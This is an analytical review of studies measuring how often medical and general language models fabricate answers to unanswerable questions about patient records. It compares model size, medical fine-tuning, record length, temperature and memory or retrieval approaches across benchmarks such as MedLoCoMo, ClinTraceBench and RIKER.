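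This explanation fits Meditron3-70B and Med42-70B best, since they seem to have lost the ability to abstain while keeping much of the ability to answer. It is still a conjecture, because Dada and colleagues did not compare models trained with and without unanswerable questions. Some developers also disclosed little about how they trained their models, and OpenBioLLM's developers had published no details.

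Short training texts are a weaker explanation. Exam questions run to about a paragraph, and a model fine-tuned on them might lose some of its ability to use a record of 5,500 words. But it should then get worse both at finding answers that are in the record and at noticing when they aren't, and the two 70B models don't fit that pattern. Meditron3 started from Llama 3.1, which accepts far longer inputs than Llama 3, yet both its versions still lost more than 50 points. Dada and colleagues don't report how long the training texts were, so nobody can test this explanation properly from their results.

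The quality of the general counterpart explains more. Dada and colleagues suggest that medical training helped the Mistral models because they started out weak, and that it filled gaps the developers of newer general models had already closed. Zephyr-7B, a general model also built on Mistral, did about as well as the medical ones. A strong starting model can also lose more performance, which may partly explain why Med42 lost so much more at 70B than at 8B.

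The largest gain in the table, Internist.ai's 45.55 points, may not come mainly from medical training. The paper lists the model's starting point as Mistral-7B-v0.1, which had been pretrained but not taught to follow instructions. Internist.ai's developers then added supervised fine-tuning. If the gain is measured from that starting point, much of it could come from learning to answer multiple-choice questions in the required way. Dada and colleagues credit the quality of the training data, since the developers carefully chose 2.3 billion tokens, while the original Meditron used 48.1 billion. Both explanations are plausible, and results from one model aren't enough to choose between them.

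### Newer medical models

All the models in that comparison are now well out of date. Warner and colleagues excluded such models from *Medmarks* for that reason and tested six newer ones, including three versions of MedGemma, which Google built from its general model Gemma 3. They ranked the models by win rate, the share of other models that a model beats on each test, averaged across tests with somewhat more weight given to larger ones.

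MedGemma came out ahead of Gemma 3 at both sizes. At 4B the win rate rose from 0.321 to 0.378, and at 27B from 0.461 to 0.502. The other results are less clear:

- AntAngelMed's gain over its counterpart, Ling Flash 2.0, is 0.035 in the paper's text but only 0.002 in one of its tables.
- Baichuan-M2 beat its counterpart by 0.052, but it writes out a chain of reasoning before answering and the counterpart does not, so the reasoning may account for the gain.
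- Baichuan-M3 scored slightly below its counterpart on tests with fixed answers, at 0.598 against 0.603, and clearly above it on open-ended ones.

These are gains in general medical ability, and Med42-70B's exam results show that such gains can be a poor measure of abstention. The average LongHealth scores that Warner and colleagues report, 83% and 80%, are for its first two tasks, not the missing-answer task.

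*Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* comes closer to measuring fabrication. It tested a range of models on 260 prompts and sorted their errors into seven categories, including errors about the supplied context. MedGemma did significantly better than Gemma 3 in every category.

As a group, the medical models had a slight advantage. MedGemma and HuatuoGPT, another medical model, hallucinated on 64% of prompts, compared with 67% for the general models. With 260 prompts, chance could easily move one model's rate by three points. The researchers chose 131 of the prompts because they had made GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 hallucinate every time, so both rates are far higher than a clinician would see in ordinary use.

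MedGemma shows that medical training doesn't always make a model hallucinate more. But none of the seven categories measures abstention, so the study can't show whether MedGemma avoided the drop in performance that OpenBioLLM and Meditron3 had on the missing-answer task. The study also doesn't explain why MedGemma did better than Gemma 3. The reason could be Google's newer starting model, or its presumably greater resources for checking that the model kept its general abilities.

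### Medical models against unrelated general models

The most striking figures against medical models come from comparisons without matched pairs. *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025) tested seven general models and four medical ones on seven hallucination tasks. The median share of replies without a hallucination was 76.6% for the general models and 51.3% for the medical ones. The paper's test statistic implies that, if each general model is compared with each medical one, the general model did better in 27 of the 28 comparisons.

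The difference is consistent, but the two groups differed in much more than medical training. The general models included Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest available at the time, which scored 87.6% without special prompting. Three of the four medical models, PMC-LLaMA, MedAlpaca-13B and AlphaCare-13B, were small and derived from Meta's early LLaMA models. The fourth was MedGemma, whose scores ranged from 28.6% to 61.9%. The paper concludes that safety comes from reasoning ability and broad knowledge, not from "narrow optimization". The claim about reasoning and knowledge may well be right, but comparing Gemini 2.5 Pro with fine-tuned LLaMA models can't show that the fine-tuning did any harm.

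The tasks are also quite different from answering questions about a patient record. They come from Med-HALT, the test with fake medical questions described earlier. Its other tasks include judging whether a suggested exam answer is right, choosing "None of the above", and recalling a research article's title from its identification number in the PubMed database. Inventing a title is a hallucination only in the wider sense, and it is weak evidence of whether the same model would invent a dose of amlodipine when given two discharge letters.

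*Readable but Not Controllable* (2026) has the same weakness. On about 21,000 medical questions, it reports hallucination rates of 44.6% for BioMistral-7B, 55.7% for the original Meditron-7B and 57.3% for PMC-LLaMA-7B, compared with 20.8% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The general model is the newest of the four. Among the medical models, the rate rises with the age of the starting model, from BioMistral, built on Mistral, to PMC-LLaMA, built on the first LLaMA. The age of the starting model could therefore explain the whole difference.

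Most studies of models that interpret medical images have found that medically trained models hallucinate more than general ones. *MedVH* compared the two on six types of task designed to provoke hallucinations. The medical models hallucinated more, even though they did better on standard medical tasks. Dada and colleagues found the same split between exam performance and reliability with text.

*Benchmarking VLM Medical Hallucination across 5 Modalities* (2026) compared models of equal size across five kinds of image. On every kind, two general models beat medical ones: LLaVA-1.5 beat LLaVA-Med at 7B, and Qwen3-VL beat MedGemma at 4B. The LLaVA models are fairly closely related, so their result is some evidence that medical training does harm. The other pair is not matched, because MedGemma was built on Gemma 3, not Qwen. MedGemma could be an improvement on Gemma 3 and still lose to Qwen3-VL.

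A hospital choosing a model would care more about that second result. General models improve quickly, and a medical model keeps the limits of the general model it started from. In Dada and colleagues' tests, the general model Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 did better than BioMistral-DARE, which added medical training to the previous version of Mistral-7B-Instruct. In *Medmarks*, Baichuan-M2 beat the general model it was built on but lost narrowly to Qwen3 30B-A3B, a newer general model of about the same size, on the tests with fixed answers. Baichuan-M2 stayed ahead on the open-ended tests.

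## Do larger models invent less?

A larger model costs more to run, so a hospital needs to know whether it invents fewer answers. It often does compared with smaller models in the same family, which is a series that one developer releases in several sizes. Size is a poor guide when comparing models from different families. The fullest evidence comes from *MedLoCoMo*, a July 2026 test that put the same near-miss questions to three sizes of each of two general families.

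### From hospital records to near-miss questions

The test uses MIMIC-IV, the same Boston hospital database as *ClinTraceBench*. The researchers took 100 patients from a shortlist weighted towards people with many admissions, and kept only admissions with a discharge summary. The average history has about 30 admissions and 74,500 tokens, and the longest has 64 admissions and 156,528 tokens.

For each admission, a program gathered the discharge notes, radiology reports, diagnoses, procedures and microbiology results. Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, turned this material into a conversation between a doctor and the patient. It also briefly summarized each admission and was given that summary when it wrote up the next one, so that chronic diseases would carry over between stays. The models under test received the conversations, not the original notes.

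Qwen3-235B then wrote three questions about each admission, two answerable and one unanswerable. It wrote the same number of questions that draw on several admissions, and a third of those are also unanswerable. Akinrele and colleagues, who reused the test, reprint an answerable question about why doctors withheld a patient's Coumadin, a brand of warfarin, after a procedure. The answer is the risk of bleeding from a tube site. If the conversation names no replacement drug, a near-miss version might be: "Which drug did the doctors give in place of Coumadin?"

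Besides the 300 or so questions mentioned earlier, human reviewers checked about 50 conversations against the source material and found no faults. This is good evidence that the conversations are accurate, but they may be unrealistic. The instructions were to use language a patient could understand, so the conversations probably lack much of the shorthand and repetition of real notes.

### Abstention at each size

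The table gives results, in percentages, for the eleven models whose names include their size and for GPT-5.1. Half of the unanswerable questions are about one admission, and the other half are about several.

| Model | Right answers to answerable questions | Abstention accuracy, one admission | Abstention accuracy, several admissions | Abstention accuracy, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-4B | 18.6 | 0.2 | 1.1 | 0.7 |
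| Gemma3-12B | 33.3 | 10.1 | 70.9 | 40.5 |
| Gemma3-27B | 33.9 | 33.3 | 72.7 | 53.0 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 50.8 | 40.5 | 48.7 | 44.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 58.4 | 38.6 | 39.0 | 38.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 56.1 | 92.3 | 92.3 | 92.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 64.2 | 89.0 | 91.4 | 90.2 |
| MedGemma-4B | 22.7 | 7.9 | 11.7 | 9.8 |
| MedGemma-27B | 25.1 | 56.4 | 72.9 | 64.6 |
| MedMO-4B | 12.7 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| MedMO-8B | 18.0 | 0.0 | 4.4 | 2.2 |
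| Lingshu-32B | 24.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The largest model in every family abstained most reliably, but abstention did not improve steadily with size. Gemma3 gained 39.8 points when its size tripled and another 12.5 when it more than doubled. Qwen3.5 lost 5.8 points between 4B and 9B, then gained 53.5 between 9B and 27B. The loss is probably not due to chance, because the test included nearly 6,000 unanswerable questions, although they concern only 100 patients.

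Three points per family are too few to fit a curve that predicts how the next size would perform. Developers may also change the amount of training text or the training method between models in the same family. The jump at 27B may therefore be due as much to how Alibaba trained that model as to its parameter count.

Size alone is a poor guide to how often models from different families invent answers. At 27B, Qwen3.5 abstained on 92.3% of the unanswerable questions and Gemma3 on 53.0%. Qwen3.5-4B did slightly better than Gemma3-12B, a model three times as large. Qwen3.5 is the newer family, and its context window is twice as long. The longest histories don't fit into Gemma3's window, but truncation doesn't directly explain why Gemma3 fabricated more, because cutting text from a history can't add a missing answer. An older Qwen model wrote the questions, and Qwen3.5 may have benefited if their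 style was familiar. If so, the 4B and 9B versions benefited little.

GPT-5.1 is presumably far larger than any of these models, though OpenAI doesn't publish its size. It scored about two points below Qwen3.5-27B.

The largest model of known size, the medical model Lingshu-32B, scored 0.0%. It answered about a quarter of the answerable questions correctly, so its replies were not simply gibberish. A score of exactly zero on 5,964 questions suggests that Lingshu worded some abstentions in ways the test's phrase list missed. If the zero is even roughly right, a 32B model fabricated more often than models an eighth of its size. Even if the zero is entirely a marking error, the 39-point gap between the two general models at 27B shows that size alone doesn't determine abstention.

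### Finding facts and declining to invent them

In this test, larger models often got better at either finding facts in a record or noticing when a fact was missing, but not both. Gemma3 27B was better at abstaining than the 12B model but hardly any better at answering. Qwen3.5 9B answered 7.6 percentage points more of the answerable questions correctly than the 4B model, but abstained less often when it should have.

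The sharpest contrast is between Qwen3.5-9B and Qwen3.5-27B on questions about several admissions. Abstention accuracy rose from 39.0% with the 9B model to 92.3% with the 27B model, while accuracy on answerable questions fell from 44.6% to 31.3%. That is about 1,590 more correct abstentions and about 790 fewer right answers.

A model only has to restate one passage to say why the doctors held back Coumadin. But to decline the question about a replacement drug, it has to search the whole conversation and then abstain rather than give a plausible answer such as heparin, another drug that prevents clots. A model can also score well on unanswerable questions merely by abstaining whenever a question looks hard.

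*MedLoCoMo* doesn't report how often models abstain on questions the record does answer, but its figures set an upper limit on this false abstention rate. The judge gives no credit for abstaining on an answerable question, so the rate can't exceed the share of answerable questions the model failed. Youden's J is abstention accuracy minus the false abstention rate, and it is zero when a model abstains equally often whether or not the record holds the answer. Subtracting the share of failed answerable questions from abstention accuracy therefore gives the lowest value J could have.

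GPT-5.1 failed 11.6% of the answerable questions about one admission, so its Youden's J on one-admission questions is at least 89.0 − 11.6, or 77 points. Qwen3.5-27B failed 19.2%, and its J is at least 73 points. Both models were clearly responding to what the record contained. On questions about several admissions, Qwen3.5-27B failed many, but its J is still at least 24 points.

Gemma3-27B's scores don't show whether it abstains because the answer is missing. It abstained on 72.7% of the unanswerable questions about several admissions, but failed 76.2% of the answerable ones. Many of those failures were probably wrong answers rather than abstentions, in which case the model did abstain more often when the record lacked the answer. But the published scores would also fit a model that abstains on about three-quarters of these questions whether or not the record contains the answer. The same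 behavior would explain why Gemma3-12B abstained seven times as often on questions about several admissions as on questions about one.

### The medical version of Gemma 3

The same results include abstention scores for MedGemma and its general counterpart, which the evidence on medical fine-tuning had lacked. MedGemma abstained more often at both sizes, with 9.8% against 0.7% at 4B and 64.6% against 53.0% at 27B. Medical fine-tuning therefore does not always weaken abstention, although the older Llama-based medical models had become much worse at it on LongHealth.

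At 4B, the medical model also answered more of the answerable questions correctly (22.7% against 18.6%), so it did better on both measures. By the test's marking, it still fabricated an answer to about nine in ten unanswerable questions.

At 27B, MedGemma's rate of correct answers fell to 25.1%, compared with 33.9% for Gemma3. It abstained better than Gemma3 only on questions about one admission. On questions about several admissions, the two models abstained equally well, but MedGemma answered only 12.9% of the answerable ones correctly, compared with 23.8% for Gemma3. Medical training may have made the 27B model more cautious without making it better at detecting that an answer is missing.

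In these four models, size affected abstention accuracy far more than medical training did. Accuracy rose by 52 points from Gemma3 4B to 27B and by 55 points from MedGemma 4B to 27B. MedGemma, the medical version, scored 9 points higher than Gemma3 at 4B and 12 points higher at 27B.

### Replacing the history with a store of short facts

In a further experiment, the researchers gave the same Gemma3 models selected facts instead of the full history. A language model first went through each history in order, one piece at a time, and extracted short dated facts into an external memory. For each question, software then picked out the stored facts closest to it in meaning and gave those to Gemma3.

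The researchers tried three kinds of memory. Editable memory let the model revise or delete earlier facts as new ones arrived, while add-only memory only let it append new facts. Sorted memory was also add-only, but separated lasting facts about the patient from dated events and from clinical relationships. For comparison, they also tried retrieving whole admissions, either by matching words or by similarity of meaning. The table shows the results for Gemma3-27B in percentages.

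| What the model received | Right answers, all | Right answers, one admission | Abstention accuracy, one admission | Abstention accuracy, several admissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 33.9 | 44.0 | 33.3 | 72.7 |
| Editable memory | 42.6 | 52.5 | 87.7 | 87.5 |
| Add-only memory | 41.1 | 52.0 | 91.4 | 89.9 |
| Sorted memory | 33.5 | 38.0 | 89.0 | 89.9 |
| Whole admissions, by words | 41.3 | 55.1 | 33.5 | 70.9 |
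| Whole admissions, by meaning | 37.5 | 46.7 | 39.4 | 72.5 |

On questions about one admission, the add-only memory raised abstention accuracy by 58 points, compared with 33 points from replacing Gemma3-4B with Gemma3-27B when both received the full history. A hospital that can't afford a larger model might therefore gain more by changing what it gives its current model than it would have gained from the larger one.

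With the editable and add-only memories, right answers rose as well, so the models had not simply become more reluctant to answer. The limits on false abstentions confirm this, provided the phrase list recognised abstentions about equally well in both conditions. For questions about one admission, Gemma3-27B's Youden's J was at most 33 points with the full history, even if it never abstained falsely, and at least 43 with the add-only memory, even if every failure on an answerable question was a false abstention. The sorted memory is a more doubtful trade-off, because right answers about one admission fell from 44.0% to 38.0%.

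The memories helped with some kinds of question but not others. With the add-only version, accuracy on medical reasoning questions rose from 41.4% to 57.1%, but accuracy on questions about the reasons for a care plan barely changed, from 46.7% to 46.9%. Retrieving whole admissions by word matching raised the care-plan figure to 56.0%, which suggests that the original conversations contained reasons that the extracted facts left out. Accuracy fell slightly on questions about how often something had happened.

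A separate experiment in *ClinTraceBench* found a similar loss. The researchers planted sentences in which a physician linked a finding to a diagnosis, then had two memory systems process the dialogues. Models that relied on the memories recovered at most one of the 19 planted links, although the laboratory results usually survived. A doctor who asks why a patient's warfarin was stopped could then get a reply that matches the memory but not the record.

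It isn't clear why the memories improved abstention so much when retrieval of whole admissions did not. Perhaps a whole admission, which averages about 2,500 tokens, still contains the passage that makes a near-miss question look answerable, while a list of short facts has less in it to mistake for an answer. The much shorter input may also have helped in itself. Retrieving short passages of the original text, with the same total length as the memories, would help distinguish between these explanations.

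Even with the memories, smaller models had lower abstention accuracy. With the add-only version, accuracy on questions about one admission was 11.7% for the 4B model, 50.2% for the 12B model and 91.4% for the 27B model.

### Size comparisons on other clinical text

The largest comparison on real notes more clearly supports the idea that larger models make fewer unsupported statements. In *Labeling Clinical Notes With Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Nazmifar and colleagues (2026) asked 46 models whether the patient in each of 380 notes from two American hospitals had each of 29 conditions, with a separate prompt for each question. A medical student and a junior radiologist had already labelled the notes.

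The Qwen 1.5 family came in eight sizes, seven of which appear below. The published figures are recall, the share of present conditions that the model reported, and precision, the share of its reported conditions that were present. The last column is calculated from these and gives the share of absent conditions that the model reported. The readers found 1,666 of 11,020 possible conditions present, which leaves 9,354 absent. The 7B model reported 78.0% of the 1,666, or about 1,300. Those made up 45.6% of its "yes" replies, so about 1,550 other "yes" replies were wrong, which is 17% of the absent conditions.

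| Size of Qwen 1.5 | Recall | Precision | Absent conditions reported as present |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 100.0% | 15.1% | 100% |
| 4B | 52.8% | 31.8% | 20% |
| 7B | 78.0% | 45.6% | 17% |
| 14B | 75.2% | 60.1% | 9% |
| 32B | 72.7% | 67.3% | 6% |
| 72B | 69.0% | 75.4% | 4% |
| 110B | 70.4% | 73.7% | 4% |

The smallest model answered yes to almost every question. From 7B upwards, the larger models reported far fewer absent conditions but missed slightly more of those that were present. Across all 42 open-weight models, with adjustments for model family, model age and note length, a tenfold increase in size multiplied the odds that a reported condition was present by about 3.6, but multiplied the odds that a present condition was reported by only 1.06.

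*Can open source large language models be used for tumor documentation*, a study of German urology notes, also found that models larger than 7 to 12 billion parameters were not consistently better at identifying tumour diagnoses and their dates.

A "yes" marked wrong may not be a fabrication. The model may have misread "no diabetes", or the readers may have missed something, since no second person labelled the same notes as a check. A yes-or-no question also makes it easier for a model to avoid inventing an answer, because "no" is an ordinary reply. Beyond a certain size, larger models did not always do better. Qwen 2.5 had the same precision, 80.9%, at 14B, 32B and 72B, and Llama 3.3 at 70B slightly outdid Llama 3.1 at 405B. The models are also old by now, with the commercial ones dating from 2024 or earlier.

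Some commercial models show the opposite pattern. In *ClinTraceBench*, Claude Haiku 4.5 abstained on 90.7% of the unanswerable questions when it received the full dialogue, while the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6 abstained on 74.7%. Haiku fabricated about 140 answers and Sonnet about 380. Although it abstained more often, Haiku recalled treatments about as well as Sonnet. The whole test cost $26 with Haiku and $106 with Sonnet.

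Some of the gap may come from how the answers were marked. A more lenient marking program raised the average abstention accuracy of the four models in the study from 76.3% to 83.8%, and Sonnet could account for much of that rise if its abstentions were longer. The two models also belong to different generations. Still, Gemini 1.5 Flash also abstained more often than the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro on the 52 insufficient contexts that Joren and colleagues labelled by hand. A larger model from the same company therefore does not necessarily invent fewer answers.

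Choosing the largest open-weight model does not guarantee fewer invented answers. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) describes the RIKER test, in which Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters fabricated more often than a Qwen3 model with 80 billion.

In one study of exam questions, a stronger model appeared to do worse than weaker ones. Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, replaced the correct option in 500 medical exam questions with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". GPT-4o chose this option 38.2% of the time and the smaller GPT-4o-mini 36.8%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-5, which had scored highest on the original questions, chose it only 19.2% of the time.

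However, removing an option takes no information out of the question. If a question describes a patient with obvious appendicitis, it still contains enough information for the diagnosis when the list omits appendicitis. A model that works out the diagnosis has some reason to reject the new option, so GPT-5's low score is weak evidence that it would invent a dose missing from a discharge letter. GPT-5 also gave wrong answers with high confidence less often than GPT-4o, on 18.6% of the questions compared with 42.8%.

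Research on code suggests why near-miss questions remain difficult for large models. *Refusing the Impossible* (2026) asked 17 models for programs that nobody could write correctly. Some requests were theoretically impossible, and others relied on software components that sounded real but did not exist. On the impossible requests, the average hallucination rate fell from 84% for models of up to 7 billion parameters to 32% for those of at least 80 billion. On the requests with made-up components, it fell only from 88% to 61%. When a request named a non-existent package for the programming languages JavaScript or Rust, even the largest models went along with it 85% of the time.

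## Does a longer record make invention more likely?

Models usually fabricate more when they receive a longer record, but for most of them the increase is modest, and length itself may not be the cause. A longer record also contains more text that resembles the missing answer, such as the dose of a different drug or a potassium result from the previous year. An experiment that only compares short records with long ones can't separate the effect of these near matches from the effect of length.

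### The same test at three lengths

The largest set of measurements comes from RIKER, a test that uses business documents instead of patient records. Roig (2026) introduced it in January for the software company Kamiwaza AI, in *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems*. For RIKER, a program writes leases, sales agents' field reports and staff evaluations from a database. The same people and properties recur across the documents, as they would in a company's files.

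Some of the unanswerable questions ask about a person or company that appears in none of the documents, although the name comes from the same list as the names that do appear. These resemble the question about the woman's warfarin. Others ask about an optional detail that one document omits, such as the pet deposit in a lease with no pet clause, and resemble the question about her dose of amlodipine. RIKER reports a single fabrication rate for both kinds of question.

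Roig's larger study from March 2026, *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, tested 35 open-weight models on about 32,000 tokens of these documents. It also tested 26 of them on 128,000 tokens and 11 on 200,000, leaving out models that did not support the longer inputs. The table shows the lowest fabrication rate, in percent, that each of ten models reached under any settings, so ordinary users would probably see somewhat higher rates. A dash means that the model was not tested at that length.

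| Model | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 1.19 | 3.19 | – |
| MiniMax M2 | 6.55 | 7.22 | – |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 7.04 | 7.99 | 10.25 |
| GLM 4.6 | 7.04 | 13.75 | 69.53 |
| GLM 4.7 | 16.27 | 10.42 | 46.73 |
| Qwen3 235B | 19.84 | 22.08 | 33.15 |
| Qwen3 4B (2507 version) | 25.30 | 29.79 | 26.02 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 28.08 | 38.82 | 43.29 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.98 | 32.15 | – |
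| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.50 | 56.67 | – |

From 32,000 to 128,000 tokens, 19 of the 26 models fabricated more and seven fabricated less, with a median change of about +4 points. All 11 models tested at 200,000 tokens fabricated more than they had at 32,000, with a median rise of about 10 points.

GLM 4.6 and Qwen3 Next fabricated answers to unanswerable questions at the same rate at the shortest length. At the longest, GLM 4.6 fabricated answers to more than two-thirds of these questions and Qwen3 Next to about a tenth.

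The March study emphasizes that none of the 11 models it tested at 200,000 tokens stayed below 10%. Those 11 did not include the five models with the lowest rates at 32,000 tokens, some of which, such as GLM 4.5, might have stayed below 10%.

The study reports that three models fabricated less at 128,000 tokens than at 32,000, and that all three did poorly on the test overall. But GLM 4.7's fabrication rate also fell, from 16.27% to 10.42%, while its overall accuracy dropped by only about 3 points. Its fabrication rate then rose to 46.73% at 200,000 tokens, so a model that improves at one longer length can get much worse at the next.

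The smaller changes could be noise. RIKER uses different documents and questions at each length, and the choice of questions alone can change the fabrication rate. In January, Roig asked ten models four sets of questions about the same 128,000-token documents. Qwen3 235B fabricated answers to 11.2% of the unanswerable questions in one set and 18.5% in another. The other nine models' rates varied by 0.7 to 5.8 points across the sets. A slightly harder set of questions could therefore account for a median rise of 4 points between two lengths.

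Very small question sets make comparisons between input lengths even less reliable. In the January study, Qwen3 Next had a fabrication rate of 40.9% at 32,000 tokens and 9.6% at 128,000. This difference is weak evidence that a longer input helps, because the 32,000-token test had only about 11 unanswerable questions, repeated eight times. With more questions in March, the rate at 32,000 tokens was 7.04%.

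The software that runs a model can affect its fabrication rate more than length does. At 32,000 tokens, DeepSeek V3.1 fabricated answers 14.38% of the time on one set of servers and 6.35% on another, probably because the servers ran different versions of the same program. Its lowest rate rose by only one percentage point between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. The rises at 200,000 tokens are stronger evidence that length matters, because they are larger and occurred in all 11 models.

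RIKER also shows that a model's skill at finding facts is a poor guide to how often it fabricates. At 32,000 tokens, with the settings that gave the best overall accuracy, Llama 3.1 70B correctly answered 90% of the questions about facts in a single document but fabricated answers to 53% of the unanswerable questions. GLM 4.5 Air scored 91% and 6%. Many tests of long inputs hide one fact in a long text and ask the model to find it, and these two models would score about the same on such a test.

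### Temperature

*Temperature* is a setting that controls how much chance affects the choice of each token. At 0, the software always picks the most likely token, and at higher temperatures it picks less likely ones more often. Users who want factual answers commonly set it to 0, but *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* argues that this is often the wrong choice.

The study compared temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1 across 90 combinations of model, length and hardware. A temperature of 0 gave the best overall accuracy in 54 of them, but a higher temperature gave the lowest fabrication rate in 48. The study concludes that a temperature of 0 can increase hallucination for most models.

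That comparison is uneven because it sets three higher temperatures against 0 alone. If temperature made no difference, 0 would be best in about a quarter of the combinations, or 22 or 23, but it was best in 42. Unless a single higher temperature was best in nearly all of the other 48, 0 was the best setting for avoiding fabrication more often than any other.

The better argument against a temperature of 0 is that it makes models more likely to repeat themselves without finishing a reply. With 128,000 tokens of documents, Llama 3.1 8B did this in 14% of its replies at temperature 0 and 2% at temperature 1. For GLM 4.7 with 200,000 tokens, the figures were 2.6% and 0.05%.

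However, endless replies don't explain why fabrication rises with length. Roig found in January that they occurred mainly on questions that required counting or comparing across documents, and rarely on unanswerable ones. When Roig raised GLM 4.6's temperature from 0.4 to 1 at 200,000 tokens, endless replies fell from 184 to 4, but overall accuracy fell from 37% to 27%.

The choice of model affects the fabrication rate far more than the temperature does. At 32,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 70B had a fabrication rate of 53.0% at the temperature that gave the best overall accuracy and 49.5% at the temperature that gave the least fabrication.

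### The last visit or the whole history

*ClinTraceBench* tested DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the same 1,500 unanswerable questions with different versions of each patient's history. Each model received the questions with the whole dialogue between patient and clinician, with only the most recent visit, with no record, and with five kinds of selection or summary.

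The table gives averages for the four models. The strict and lenient columns show abstention accuracy under the two marking programs. The last column comes from a separate set of 1,500 questions about laboratory values that the whole dialogue does state. Input lengths are approximate averages for DeepSeek-V3 over the entire test.

| What the model received | Input, tokens | Abstention, strict | Abstention, lenient | Stated lab values found |
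|---|---|---|---|---|
| No record | 80 | 31.1% | 35.3% | 0.2% |
| Summary written by a model | 750 | 81.4% | 88.0% | 35.6% |
| Last visit only | 850 | 92.4% | 93.0% | 13.9% |
| Extracted facts (Mem0) | 1,000 | 82.3% | 84.2% | 50.7% |
| Linked notes (A-Mem) | 1,900 | 82.5% | 84.1% | 45.6% |
| Five retrieved visits | 3,200 | 79.8% | 83.2% | 77.6% |
| Table of events by visit | 5,500 | 53.5% | 79.1% | 90.4% |
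| Whole dialogue | 5,900 | 76.3% | 83.8% | 81.1% |

All four models abstained more reliably when given only the last visit than when given the whole dialogue. Haiku's abstention accuracy was 99.4% with the last visit and 90.7% with the whole dialogue, while GPT-4o-mini's was 89.5% and 69.8%. The average gap was 16 points under strict marking and 9 under lenient marking. The fabrication rate under lenient marking was still higher with the whole dialogue (16.2%) than with the last visit (7.0%).

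The last column shows that the models found 13.9% of the laboratory values when given only the last visit, compared with 81.1% when given the whole dialogue. The lower figure doesn't necessarily mean that they declined everything, because the median patient has ten visits and the last one probably contains only a small share of the values in the questions. A model that answered whenever that visit contained the value, and abstained otherwise, might well score about 14%.

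Those abstentions would be correct for the text the model received, but not for the patient's record. A clinician who reads "not in the record" needs to know whether the model had the whole record or only one visit. Retrieval creates the same problem on a smaller scale. The software included the right visit among the five it retrieved for 92.6% of the answerable questions. For the rest, a careful model may report that the record doesn't contain the answer when it is in a visit the model never received.

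The result with no record is harder to interpret. *ClinTraceBench* concludes that any patient context improves abstention, because the average abstention rate was only 31.1% without a record. But Haiku scored zero on 1,500 questions, which is hard to believe when it abstained on 90.7% with the whole dialogue. A model asked about a missing dialogue might well ask for the text, and the marking program might count that request as an answer. *ClinTraceBench* attributes Haiku's missing scores on two other tasks without a record to strict marking.

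By contrast, adding the whole dialogue made almost no difference to how often GPT-4o-mini invented an answer. Its abstention accuracy was 68.5% without a record and 69.8% with the dialogue.

The researchers also sorted 307 replies, all based on the whole dialogue, that the strict program had marked as fabrications. About a third were abstentions in unusual wording. Of the remaining roughly 204, 54% gave a specific value and about 42% were a bare "yes" or "no".

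According to the study, this is evidence that the models mostly invented plausible details instead of confusing one visit with another. But the categories don't separate these two errors, because a potassium result copied from the wrong date is also a specific value. Someone would have to check each value against the rest of the dialogue to see whether it was copied from another visit or invented.

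### Five ways of supplying a longer history

Akinrele and colleagues compared longer histories, using 1,000 questions from *MedLoCoMo*, 286 of them unanswerable. They tested four small models: Qwen3-8B, Mistral 7B, Llama 3.2 3B and GLM-4-9B. Each model received the full history, as far as its context window allowed, or one of four selections of up to 7,000 tokens:

- the most recent admissions
- passages of the original text that best matched the question
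- short facts that another model had extracted from each admission
- a mixture of passages and facts

With the full history, Mistral produced a valid reply to only 179 of the 1,000 questions, and the researchers counted every failure as wrong. The table therefore shows the averages with and without Mistral.

| What the models received | Right answers, four models | Abstention accuracy, four models | Right answers, without Mistral | Abstention accuracy, without Mistral |
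|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | 44.8% | 14.8% | 57.4% | 14.0% |
| Recent admissions | 44.3% | 30.7% | 40.2% | 21.2% |
| Matching passages | 61.9% | 28.7% | 60.0% | 22.0% |
| Extracted facts | 50.2% | 33.5% | 47.7% | 23.9% |
| Passages and facts | 63.1% | 30.9% | 61.8% | 25.4% |

Across all four models, replacing the full history with extracted facts raised abstention accuracy from 14.8% to 33.5%. Without Mistral, the gain shrinks from about 19 points to 10. Correct answers also fell by about 10 points, so the other three models may simply have become more reluctant to answer.

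The mixture of passages and facts gives better evidence that selection helps. Across the three models other than Mistral, it raised abstention accuracy from 14.0% to 25.4% and right answers from 57.4% to 61.8%. If the models had simply answered less often, they would have given fewer right answers. But even with the best selection, these three models fabricated an answer to about three-quarters of the unanswerable questions.

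Small models may benefit less from shorter inputs, as Gemma3-4B did in *MedLoCoMo*'s memory experiment. A shorter input can even make abstention worse. When Qwen3-8B received extracted facts instead of the full history, its abstention rate on unanswerable questions about several admissions fell from 7.0% to zero, although its abstention accuracy on questions about one admission rose from 26.6% to 37.1%. Perhaps a list of facts from different admissions makes comparing them look easier than the record allows, but the study doesn't test this.

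When Qwen3-8B was given only recent admissions, it answered 83.8% of the questions correctly if the evidence was in the last few admissions, but only 36.1% if it was more than 20 admissions back. With the mixture of passages and facts, it answered 61.1% correctly when the evidence was that old. Selecting parts of the record also made replies easier to check. The models had to cite their sources, and on average 48.7% of the admissions they cited were the right ones with matching passages, compared with 22.0% when they were given the full history.

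The full-history results are harder to interpret because the researchers had to cut the longer histories for Qwen3-8B and Mistral, which accept only 32,000 tokens. They estimated the average history at about 35,000 tokens, but *MedLoCoMo* counts about 74,500 for the same 100 patients. If the higher count is right, these two models received less than half of an average history. Some prompts may also have exceeded the limit without the researchers knowing, and the software could then have cut off part of the instructions.

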